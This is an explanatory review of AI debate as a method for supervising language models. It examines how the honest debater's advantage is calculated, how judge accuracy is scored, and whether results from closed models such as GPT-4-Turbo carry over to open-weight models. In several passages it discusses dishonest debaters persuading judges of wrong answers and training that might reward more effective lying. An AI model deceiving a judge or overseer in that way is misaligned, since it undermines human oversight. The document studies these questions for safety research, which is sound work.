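# The Honest Debater's Advantage on Closed Frontier Models and Open-Weight Models

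## What is the honest debater's advantage, and why does it matter which models it was measured on?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two language models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. The honest debater is the one arguing for the correct answer. Researchers assign the sides in most experiments, so "honest" describes the debater's side, not its motives.

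The honest-debater advantage is how much more persuasive a debater is when it argues for the correct answer than when it argues for the incorrect one. Researchers express it in rating points, on a scale like the one used in chess. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported that the advantage grows as debaters become more persuasive. Nearly all of its debaters were commercial models, which outsiders can use only through a developer's service. The trend might therefore be a property of debate or only of those models, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes to use debate to supervise more capable systems.

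### A debate about a story

One debate in Khan and colleagues' experiments is about a science-fiction story with a boy called Eddie and his friend Teena. The debaters are given the question of who Teena is and what part she plays in the first two chapters. The correct answer is that she joins Eddie on a hike to look for uranium, and they find none but enjoy lunch together. The incorrect answer is that she joins him on a hike during which he teaches her all about isotopes. Both debaters have read the story, but the judge has not and sees only what they write, including their quotations. A simple program marks the quotations that match the story exactly.

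The dishonest debater opened with a strong passage in which Eddie explains how scientists put small pieces of other elements into a pile of uranium. The honest debater replied that this conversation takes place at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain what a radioisotope is. By the last round, the dishonest debater mainly argued that Teena keeps learning from Eddie throughout the story, a weaker claim than the answer it had to defend. Khan and colleagues remark that a single advocate could easily have found convincing quotations for either answer. An opponent who knew the same text was needed to show that the passage came from the wrong scene.

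### Why anyone would supervise by debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly. People can train a model on some tasks by showing it what to do. For others, such as a robot's backflip, nobody can demonstrate the behaviour, but people can recognise it and train the model by rating its attempts. On harder tasks, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. A second model could point out the flaw, but the person must then decide whether the flaw is real, and that may take a further criticism. Debate lets the two sides continue until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to settle.

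Counting prime numbers shows how this can work. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After n splits, a range of 2ⁿ numbers shrinks to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. If Bob plays well, the judge can catch a false total without counting the primes.

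Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. Let H be a judge limited to computations whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the question q. Working alone, the judge computes H(q). If one model can offer an argument x, the judge can answer questions of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) is true", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" condition. With polynomially many turns, the judge can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy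 because no real model or human judge meets its conditions.

In practice, Irving and colleagues' proposal rests on what they call its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They left this claim to be tested by experiment, and their own experiment was small. A program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing them. Neither player could misreport a pixel, so the test left out most of what makes a lie in ordinary language persuasive. Irving and colleagues also worried that people might keep believing what they already believed, whatever the honest debater said. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised further doubts about whether the central claim holds for statements that nobody can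 easily check, and whether people can still judge accurately when the debaters are far better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### Two claims in one

Researchers have since turned the central claim into two measurable claims. The first is that a debater persuades the judge more often when it argues for the correct answer. The second is that this advantage grows as debaters become more persuasive. A study can confirm the first without finding evidence for the second.

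For supervising future systems, it matters more whether the honest debater's advantage grows or shrinks as models improve. Debate becomes more reliable with more capable models only if the advantage keeps growing. If it stays the same size, judges do no better or worse with strong debaters than with weak ones. If it shrinks, then at some level of skill a lie becomes as convincing as the truth, and a debate between two models at that level gives the judge no help in finding the correct answer. Judge accuracy (the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer) could be high in present-day experiments even if the advantage is shrinking, because today's debaters have not reached that level.

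Whether the honest debater's advantage grows or shrinks as models become more persuasive also matters for training. Irving and colleagues meant debate as a training game in which each model learns to win. A developer can reward winning without knowing the correct answers, which nobody has for the hardest questions. Such training pushes models to become more persuasive. This leads to more truthful verdicts if the advantage grows with persuasiveness, but if it shrinks, the training rewards more effective lying. Most of the evidence on this point is indirect because it comes from inference-only studies, in which researchers prompt existing models to debate without training them to do so.

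### What the comparisons control for

Information asymmetry, where the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot, is one of three experimental designs that recur in this literature. The story about Teena is an example. This design controls for the judge's ability to work out the answer without the debate. Irving and colleagues suggested hidden information because the models of 2018 were mostly weaker than people, so a debater who knows more had to stand in for one who reasons better. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that advanced systems will probably also differ from their supervisors in reasoning and factual knowledge, and a hidden text tests neither gap.

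In direct question answering, the judge sees the question and the possible answers but no arguments. This controls for what the judge already knows. For example, a model may have seen the question in its training data. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that without such a baseline, nobody can tell this prior knowledge from the effect of the debate.

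In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it. Researchers run this for both the correct and the incorrect answer. Comparing debate with consultancy controls for the benefit of hearing from any well-informed advocate, so the remaining difference comes from having two sides. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. It is more useful for checking the direction of the trend. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Persuasive skill alone therefore does not favour the truth, and the trend in debate depends in some way on the opponent.

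### Closed models, open-weight models and unreleased systems

A language model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model through its own service, often an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, then run and retrain it as far as the licence allows. Only the developer can use an unreleased system. These three kinds of model differ in four ways that matter to someone who studies debate.

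| What an outside researcher can do | Closed model | Open-weight model | Unreleased system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt it | Yes, on the developer's terms | Yes | No |
| Read its token probabilities | Sometimes, and often only in part | Yes, in full | No |
| Retrain it | Only where the developer offers this | Yes | No |
| Rerun it years later | Only while the developer keeps it running | Yes, from a saved copy | No |

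Prompting is enough to stage a debate, but token probabilities can help make the debaters more persuasive. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Khan and colleagues used these probabilities for best-of-N sampling, which means generating N candidate arguments and keeping the most persuasive. They showed each candidate to GPT-4-Turbo, a closed model from OpenAI, and scored it by the probability that GPT-4-Turbo would name the debater's side as correct. They used only the five most likely tokens, and when the letter they needed was not among them, they gave the candidate a score so low that it was eliminated. Kenton and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind but had no access to such probabilities for their main debater, Gemini Pro 1.5. They instead asked the model to choose the most persuasive of four arguments.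 The two studies therefore used the term "best-of-N" for different kinds of selection, partly because the teams had access to different model outputs.

Retraining matters because debate is meant as a training method, and because a researcher who suspects that part of a model's training produced a result would want to change that part and repeat the experiment. Researchers can retrain a closed model only if its developer sells that service. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) only GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, and found that it could not produce compelling debates. They hoped later researchers would fine-tune GPT-4-Turbo, but OpenAI is now phasing out its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, active existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, and models they have already fine-tuned will run only until OpenAI retires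 the base model.

Retirement also limits replication, because a model that OpenAI has shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Khan and colleagues ran their experiments with human judges between November 2023 and January 2024, and they identify their strongest debater only as GPT-4-Turbo, without the dated version. A user of OpenAI's developer forum, replying to a *Deprecation notice*, wrote that two preview versions of that model, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-0125-preview, went out of service on 26 March 2026. If the user is right, outsiders can probably no longer repeat the 2024 experiments with the same debater, but they can still have new judges rule on the transcripts that Khan and colleagues released. Kenton and colleagues included one open-weight model, Gemma 7B, hoping to make replication easier, but their main debater was closed.

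Outsiders cannot run experiments on unreleased systems, so they have to judge debate between such systems from the developer's reports or from a trend measured on other models. Whether that trend holds for unreleased systems depends on what causes it.

### Three readings of the result

On the most hopeful reading, the advantage and its growth appear in any sufficiently able model. A lie has to fit with everything else in the story, and a more able opponent more reliably finds where it does not. The prime-counting game and the debate about Teena both work this way. If this reading is correct, open-weight and closed models of equal ability should show the same trend, and there is some reason to expect it in unreleased systems too. But a defender of this reading can dismiss any failure by saying the model was not able enough, so a fair test needs a measure of ability that does not come from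 the debates.

The advantage may also be a by-product of how commercial developers train their models. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Those ratings tend to favour honest answers, so a model trained this way may be a poor liar. Khan and colleagues saw debaters concede when they had to defend an incorrect answer, and chose questions with a plausible wrong answer partly to make this rarer. On other question sets, changing the prompts did not eliminate the concessions. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that RLHF may hamper the dishonest side, and suggest repeating the work with models trained only to be helpful. If a judge finds the truth because one debater is reluctant to lie, the result is weak evidence about debates between models without that reluctance.

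This explanation accounts for the size of the honest side's advantage better than for how that advantage changes. If reluctance to argue dishonestly were the only cause, selecting the most persuasive of many arguments should help the dishonest side most, since that side has more room to improve. Khan and colleagues explain their consultancy results this way, but in debate, selection helped the honest side more. This does not rule out reluctance, because the choice of underlying model affected persuasiveness more than selection did, and a developer's most persuasive model may also be the one with the most training in honesty. A plain comparison of open-weight and closed models cannot settle the matter either, because the explanation concerns a model's training, which publishing the weights does not undo. The version of Gemma 7B that Kenton and colleagues used, for example, had also been through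 instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

The result may hold only on certain tasks or with certain judges. Kenton and colleagues found an advantage for the correct side with all five of their debaters. The advantage seemed to grow slightly as debaters became more persuasive on tasks where they could quote a text hidden from the judge, but showed no clear trend on tasks without one. Much of the advantage may come from quotations that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues concede that, without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

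The choice of judge also seems to matter. Carro and colleagues showed debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments to people and to language models weaker than the debaters. The people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The sizes of these changes are hard to compare because the models started from a much higher level than the people did. Claude Opus 4.5 played both sides in every debate, so the experiment compares judges but doesn't show whether the advantage grows with more persuasive debaters.

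## How is the advantage calculated, and when can two studies be compared?

Calculating the honest debater's advantage starts with win rates. Khan and colleagues define a debater's win rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks that debater's answer. A debater might win only because its answers were easier to defend, so they ran every match twice, swapping sides the second time, and averaged the two win rates. The debater whose average is above one half is the more persuasive. Model judges also tend to favour an answer for its position, A or B, so the judge read each transcript twice, with the positions swapped the second time. None of these steps requires knowing the correct answers.

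### From win rates to ratings

Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters in a tournament. Playing every debater against every other would have taken 190 matches, so they ran 40 and paired debaters with similar records. They then fitted Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, to the results. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the predicted win rate of debater 1 is:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400))

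Two debaters with equal ratings each have a predicted win rate of 50%, and every 400-point lead multiplies the predicted odds of winning by ten. A program searches for the ratings that bring the predicted win rates closest to the observed ones. Each debater's resulting aggregate rating covers both kinds of assignment and serves as the measure of persuasiveness.

The advantage does require the correct answers. Each debater now counts as two players, with a rating C for the matches in which it argues for the correct answer and a rating I for those in which it argues for the incorrect one. When debater 1 has the correct answers and debater 2 the incorrect ones, the formula becomes:

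win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((I₂ − C₁) / 400))

The honest-debater advantage is C − I for the same debater. Here are two invented debaters:

| | Debater X | Debater Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rating when correct (C) | +120 | −60 |
| Rating when incorrect (I) | −80 | −120 |
| Advantage (C − I) | 200 | 60 |
| Predicted judge accuracy when two copies debate | 76% | 59% |

The last row comes from putting the same debater on both sides of the formula. For X, the copy arguing for the correct answer leads by 200 points, so the judge should pick that answer in 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 76%, of the debates. For Y, a lead of 60 points gives 59%.

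When X debates Y, X should win 80% of the time with the correct answers, because it leads by 240 points. With the incorrect answers, it trails by 20 points and should win 47%. The average is about 64%, which puts X's aggregate rating about 96 points above Y's. X is more persuasive overall and further ahead when it argues for the correct answer, the pattern Khan and colleagues reported.

The arithmetic does not require that pattern. A debater Z rated +20 on both sides would have nearly the same aggregate rating as X but no advantage, and a judge watching two copies of Z debate would do no better than chance.

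Matches between two different debaters are not enough to measure either one's advantage. The leads in the matches between X and Y, 240 and 20 points, add up to 260, which is the sum of the two debaters' advantages. Dividing the 260 points between X and Y requires a third debater who has played both, or a match between two copies of the same debater.

### Why judge accuracy is nearly the same quantity

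If A is the advantage, the predicted judge accuracy in a debate between two copies is 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400)). The formula also runs backwards:

A = 400 × log₁₀(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

The advantage and judge accuracy are nearly, but not exactly, the same quantity because Khan and colleagues measured them in different matches. They calculated the advantage from a tournament on 291 questions in which no debater faced a copy of itself, and measured judge accuracy in debates between copies on 400 other questions. If both rise with the aggregate rating, the accuracy result confirms the advantage result on new questions, but it is not a separate kind of evidence.

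The aggregate rating differs from the advantage because it depends only on which debater the judge preferred. The trend of interest is therefore how the advantage, or judge accuracy, changes with the aggregate rating.

It helps to keep the advantage and the aggregate rating separate because concessions affect them differently. Suppose two copies of a model debate, the dishonest one concedes a fifth of the questions, and the judge guesses on the rest. Accuracy is then 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%, which corresponds to an advantage of 70 points even though no argument for the truth persuaded the judge. But conceding loses matches, so it lowers the aggregate rating. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who want better debaters select for the rating rather than accuracy.

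The same gain in accuracy adds more to the advantage when judges are already highly accurate. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 70 points, while a rise from 85% to 95% adds 210. In a study whose judges already score highly, accuracy gains can therefore shrink while the advantage keeps growing steadily.

### What changes a rating besides the debater

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because the formula uses only differences between ratings. Khan and colleagues gave a rating of zero to Claude 2.1 with no argument selection, and another study could choose any other debater. A rating of +100 in one study therefore has no meaning in another. The advantage is a difference, so a new zero point leaves it unchanged, but the other changes that researchers make between studies alter it.

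The two studies may use different rating scales. The rating formula has a constant of 500 in Kenton et al. and 400 in Khan et al. If Kenton and colleagues used 500 and it isn't a misprint, an accuracy of 76% is an advantage of 250 points on their scale and 200 on Khan and colleagues' scale. Multiplying the Kenton advantages by 0.8 would then make them comparable with the Khan ones in this respect.

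There is no such correction for a different judge. After the tournament, Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to two more model judges. In one match, a GPT-4-Turbo debater beat a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater in 83% of the verdicts with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 76% with Claude 2.1 and 71% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Taken alone, those win rates imply leads of 274, 197 and 156 points, even though the arguments were identical. Human judges may also rank debaters differently than models do. Two debaters that were 139 points apart with model judges had very similar results with human judges.

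A careless judge also lowers the advantage calculated from judge accuracy. If the judge of X and Y guessed at random in half of the debates, the advantage would fall from 200 to 92 points for X and from 60 to 30 for Y. A study with a weak judge can therefore find a small advantage where a study of the same debaters with a better judge would find a large one.

The judge's prior knowledge has the opposite effect. If a judge ignores the debate and picks the correct answer from memory 80% of the time, every debater has an advantage of 241 points, whatever it writes. The aggregate ratings are all equal, because each debater wins half of its matches once the sides are swapped. This is a reason to distrust the size of an advantage on questions the judge can answer alone. But such a judge could not produce an advantage that grows with persuasiveness, because no debater would be more persuasive than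 another.

Studies also differ in how they choose the wrong answer that the dishonest debater defends. Khan and colleagues used the wrong option that human readers had marked as the most tempting. Kenton and colleagues picked a wrong option at random on most multiple-choice tasks. A random wrong option is often easier to refute, which would enlarge the advantage even with the same debaters.

The pool of opponents matters because no single rating describes a debater completely. A model that is good at exposing false quotations may gain most against opponents that invent them. If every opponent argued badly for incorrect answers, even a mediocre debater would earn a high rating when arguing for correct ones. Khan and colleagues' earlier tournament had 20 debaters and three rounds of argument. Kenton and colleagues had five debaters, and each side gave only an opening argument, so their ratings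 leave out any benefit that the honest side gets from replying.

Numerical advantages are safe to compare when the debaters faced the same opponents on the same questions, under the same rules and with the same judge. This usually means they competed in a single tournament. Two studies that don't meet these conditions can still be compared on whether the advantage is positive and whether it grows.

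The slope of the trend, the points of advantage gained per point of aggregate rating, is somewhat less sensitive to differences between studies than the advantage itself. Changing the scale constant from 400 to 500 multiplies the advantage and the aggregate rating by the same factor, so the slope stays the same. In the example of the judge who guesses half the time, the slope between Y and X falls only from about 1.5 to 1.3, although the advantages shrink by half or more. Comparing slopes does not correct for a judge who is better at noticing errors, or for questions with weaker wrong answers.

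### Measures of whether debate helps the judge

Much of the evidence on open-weight models consists of scores for the judge's performance rather than ratings. Each type of score corrects a different fault in plain accuracy.

Performance gap recovered measures how far debate lifts a judge from its score without help towards the score it would get with full information:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy with debate − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with full information − accuracy alone)

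In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a judge with full information could read the story. If a judge scores 50% alone, 74% after debate and 90% with the story, debate has recovered 24 of 40 points, or 60% of the gap. This measure makes judges with different starting points easier to compare, but it becomes unstable when the gap is small. For example, a judge who goes from 86% to 88% with a ceiling of 90% has recovered half the gap by gaining two points. Tasks without a hidden text have no obvious ceiling, so researchers have to pick a substitute, such as the debater's own accuracy.

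Macro-F1 is for judges who label a proposed solution as correct or incorrect. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used it in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* for proposer-critic debate, where one model offers a solution and a second agrees or disagrees with it before the judge rules. They preferred it to accuracy because the share of correct solutions varied between their settings and judges tend to agree with the proposer when they hear no one else.

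The calculation begins with an F1 score for each label. For the label "correct", precision is the share of the solutions the judge called correct that really were, and recall is the share of the correct solutions that the judge called correct. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same steps give an F1 score for the label "incorrect", and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two.

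If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time and a judge always agrees with it, the judge's accuracy is also 60.8%, although its verdicts carry no information. For the label "correct", precision is 0.608 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.756. The judge never uses the label "incorrect", so F1 for that label is 0. Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is 0.378.

Macro-F1 has its own bias toward judges who use both labels about equally often. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. One accepts half of the solutions and scores 0.50, while the other accepts 90% of them and scores 0.40, even though both have an accuracy of 50%. If a critic merely made the judge accept fewer solutions, macro-F1 could rise without the judge getting any better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

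The Matthews correlation coefficient avoids that problem. It is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth when both can take only two values. It runs from −1 for a judge who is always wrong to 1 for one who is always right, and random guessing gives 0 on average however often the judge says yes. Call the four possible outcomes a (correct solutions accepted), b (incorrect solutions rejected), c (incorrect solutions accepted) and d (correct solutions rejected). Then:

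Matthews coefficient = (a × b − c × d) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

If a judge accepts 50 of 60 correct solutions and rejects 30 of 40 incorrect ones, the Matthews correlation coefficient is (50 × 30 − 10 × 10) / √(60 × 60 × 40 × 40), or 0.58. The same judge has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.79. If a judge accepts every solution, the formula gives 0/0, and the coefficient is set to 0 by convention.

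A few debate studies give a correlation without naming its type. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's final judgments of COVID-19 claims correlated with the truth at 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after consultancy. These figures are Matthews coefficients if the calculation counted each judgment as either true or false, but not if it used a graded scale.

### Which measures bear on the advantage

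| Measure | Needs the correct answers | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate rating | No | Persuasiveness alone |
| Correct rating minus incorrect rating | Yes | The advantage, directly |
| Judge accuracy when two copies debate assigned sides | Yes | The advantage, after conversion |
| Performance gap recovered | Yes | Whether debate helps the judge |
| Macro-F1 or Matthews coefficient in proposer-critic debate | Yes | Whether debate helps the judge |

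The honest debater can have an advantage even when debate makes the judge less accurate. For example, if a judge picks the correct answer 70% of the time after debates between two copies of a model, the honest debater has an advantage of 147 points, even if the same judge is correct 80% of the time without reading a debate.

The honest debater's advantage cannot be calculated from proposer-critic results because nobody assigns the sides. The proposer defends its own solution, and the critic is free to agree. Comparing the judge's verdicts on correct and incorrect solutions would mix the effect of being right with the difficulty of the question, because a model tends to get the harder questions wrong. Kenton and colleagues suspect that question difficulty affected their own consultancy results, where judges were less accurate when the consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when the experimenters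 had assigned it one. Assigning each debater both answers to every question removes the problem.

Experiments that assign sides but test only one debater model give an advantage but no trend. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people were 57.6% accurate after the debates, which converts to an advantage of about 53 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Part of that figure reflects what people believed beforehand.

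## What did the first studies through commercial APIs find, and which models carried the trend?

The first researchers to try debate over long texts used people as debaters, and the debates did not help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers to questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Judges had 90 seconds to consult the story, and they did best when they saw the writers' chosen quotations without the arguments. The writers had worked independently, so none had responded to another's case. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. Under the simpler of two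 scoring rules, judges were right 72.2% of the time with both rounds of argument and 74.8% with quotations alone, which was not a significant difference.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judges completely and recruited skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Human judges were 84% accurate after these debates and 74% accurate after consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, they were 78% accurate after debate and 80% after consultancy, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 made poor use of the story. New quotations filled 127 of the 500 characters available per round, compared with 362 in debates between people, and 35% of the material it quoted was repeated. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. When it was a consultant, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time if it argued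 for the incorrect answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the correct one.

Michael and colleagues suggested that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate, while more skilled consultants make consultancy less accurate. But they compared only two levels of skill, GPT-4 and people. Testing the idea properly required many debaters of different strengths.

### How Khan and colleagues produced 20 debaters

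Khan and colleagues took their questions from the science-fiction stories in QuALITY. They kept those that every reader had answered correctly with unlimited time and that most readers had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story. Each debate had three rounds, and the two debaters wrote at the same time in each. The team prompted them to open with their own case, attack the opponent's case in the second round and answer criticism in the third. Model judges tend to prefer longer arguments, so the team asked for about 100 words per argument and rejected any shorter than 70 or longer than 150. A consultant could write twice as much per round, which gave the judge about as much to read as in a debate.

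With the team's early prompts, model judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. The final prompts explicitly told them to trust only verified quotations.

The team used best-of-N sampling and critique-and-refinement to make debaters of different strengths from the same model. Best-of-N sampling drew on up to 32 candidate arguments. In critique-and-refinement, a critic that had read the story wrote several criticisms of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised the draft. Best-of-N produced the more persuasive debaters.

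The Swiss-style tournament used 291 questions, and the debates between copies of the same debater used 400 others. Khan and colleagues stopped the tournament after four rounds instead of five because the ratings already looked representative and they did not think a fifth round was worth the API credits.

### What the judges got right

The headline figures come from the strongest set-up, in which GPT-4-Turbo argued with best-of-16 selection:

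| Judge | Direct question answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judge's figures come from only 47 questions, so each has a standard error of six or seven percentage points. On the larger set of 400 questions, debate still beat consultancy with every model judge and recovered about 60% of the performance gap. The human figures for debate and consultancy also come from 47 questions, on which 21 people made 953 judgments. Debate beat consultancy by a statistically significant margin whether or not the judges could ask questions during the exchange.

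The honest debater's advantage rose with the aggregate rating, and so did judge accuracy on the 400 other questions. In consultancy, selecting more persuasive arguments helped defenders of incorrect answers more than defenders of correct ones, and the judge became less accurate.

All three judges of the tournament debates, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge for every debater, and its verdicts produced the widest range of debater ratings.

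It is less clear that rebuttal produced these results. Model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, and in the first round neither debater has seen the other's argument. In longer debates, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate. Quotations seem to have mattered more. The judge was more accurate when GPT-4-Turbo debaters could offer only quotations than when they could also argue in their own words, and less accurate when they could offer only arguments. This fits the earlier finding by Parrish and colleagues that quotations helped people and arguments did not. An opponent can help without rebutting anything, by supplying quotations that a lone consultant would leave out.

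In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that better debaters would raise judges' accuracy further. That is reasonable, though a better dishonest debater would also choose its quotations more carefully.

The team could not get debate to work without a text hidden from the judge. They tried ten existing benchmarks with GPT-4 as both debaters and the judge. On nine of them, debate was less accurate than the best way of prompting a single model. GPT-4's debates on exam questions did not help Claude 2, a weaker judge, either. The finding of a rising advantage therefore covers only stories that the judge cannot read.

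### Which models entered the tournament

Khan and colleagues list five models as debaters: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral, the only open-weight model of the five, was used as a judge but does not appear among the 20 tournament entries. All the debaters behind the published trend were therefore closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Base model | Number of debaters | Final places with GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Ratings given as numbers |
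|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 7 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 11 | 141 with best-of-16 |
| Claude 2.1 | 7 | 4, 6, 7, 9, 12, 13, 14 | 0 with one argument, 79 with best-of-4 |
| Claude 1.3 | 1 | 15 | None |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5 | 16 to 20 | −60 with best-of-16 |

The ratings in the last column combine the verdicts of all three model judges. Khan and colleagues show the other ratings only in a graph, but they publish the win rate for every match.

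The tournament provides little evidence for comparing models. Only 15 of its 40 matches were between debaters built from different base models, because it paired debaters of similar strength. GPT-4-Turbo debated GPT-3.5-Turbo only twice. Claude 1.3's position depends on four matches, three of them against versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The team probably chose closed models for practical reasons. OpenAI's academic access programme and Anthropic's research access programme supported the work, and Anthropic and the research organisation FAR AI provided further funding. During development, the team also found that a judge weaker than GPT-4-Turbo gave confusing results.

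### Two slopes in one graph

The 20 points on the graph that Khan and colleagues published are much less informative than they look, because persuasiveness depended more on the base model than on selection. Seven points represent versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven Claude 2.1 and five GPT-3.5-Turbo. Debaters built from the same model share its knowledge, training and habits in argument.

A line through all 20 points mixes the effect of selecting better arguments from one model with the effect of switching models, and these effects can differ. Suppose three models have aggregate ratings of −100, 0 and 100 and advantages of 50, 100 and 150 points, and best-of-N adds 60 points to each model's rating without changing its advantage. A line through all the debaters would still rise, even though selecting more persuasive arguments did not help the judge.

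The published win rates roughly indicate how much each kind of change affected a debater's rating. Each lead below was calculated by putting a single win rate, from debates judged by GPT-4-Turbo, into the rating formula, so the leads are less precise than ratings fitted to the whole tournament.

| Match | Win rate of the debater named first | Implied lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo: best-of-16 against one argument | 77.4% | 214 |
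| Claude 2.1: best-of-4 against one argument | 59.9% | 70 |
| Claude 2.1: best-of-16 against best-of-4 | 55.6% | 39 |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best-of-16 against best-of-4 | 53.4% | 24 |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best-of-32 against best-of-16 | 49.5% | −3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 2.1, one argument each | 58.2% | 57 |
| GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 2.1, best-of-16 each | 53.5% | 24 |

Selection improved GPT-3.5-Turbo a lot, but its best version still lost to Claude 2.1 used without selection. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 were much closer in strength, and Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 ranked above four of the seven GPT-4-Turbo debaters.

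### The slope within one model

Khan and colleagues plotted the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo and found that judge accuracy rose with persuasiveness. Versions of a single model share the same weights and training, so if the honest side's advantage grows with N, the number of candidate arguments, the cause must be which arguments the selector keeps. This makes them better evidence than comparisons between different models that pushing a model to be persuasive makes verdicts more truthful. The honest side's lead grew even though the selector's scores varied more among arguments for the incorrect answer, which gave selection more bad arguments to discard on the dishonest side.

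This slope covers a limited range of skill. Best-of-N can only pick from arguments the model already writes, and GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after 16 candidates. The team sampled the 32 candidates with a setting that makes the output more varied, which may have lowered their quality somewhat. Training could teach a debater tactics that would never appear among 32 samples, including dishonest ones.

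GPT-4-Turbo also selected the arguments for every best-of-N debater, whichever model had written them, and then judged the tournament. A debater could therefore gain by matching this judge's preferences. Khan and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes it an assistant, select the arguments instead. Judge accuracy fell and was less strongly linked to persuasiveness.

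They argue that this does not undermine the trend, because the trend also appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. But GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments in those debates too, and the trend weakened when GPT-4-Base was the selector. GPT-4-Base may simply have been a poor selector, since it strongly favoured answers in one position. The check also assumed that debaters kept the ratings they had earned with GPT-4-Turbo as selector, which may have put some of them in the wrong place on the graph. It is therefore unclear how much of the slope depends on using GPT-4-Turbo as the selector.

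A researcher could measure the same slope without a closed debater by raising N on one open-weight model. The result would not depend on how that model compares with GPT-4-Turbo.

### The slope between models

Whether more capable models have a larger honest-debater advantage bears more directly on future systems, but the tournament included only four base models, one of them with a single debater. Even if the advantage were unrelated to persuasiveness, four models would fall into perfect rising order by chance one time in 24. The four models are also not independent, because each company contributed an older and a newer one.

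Much of the distance between models comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose versions took the bottom five places. Without it, the plot would mainly compare versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, which overlap in the ranking.

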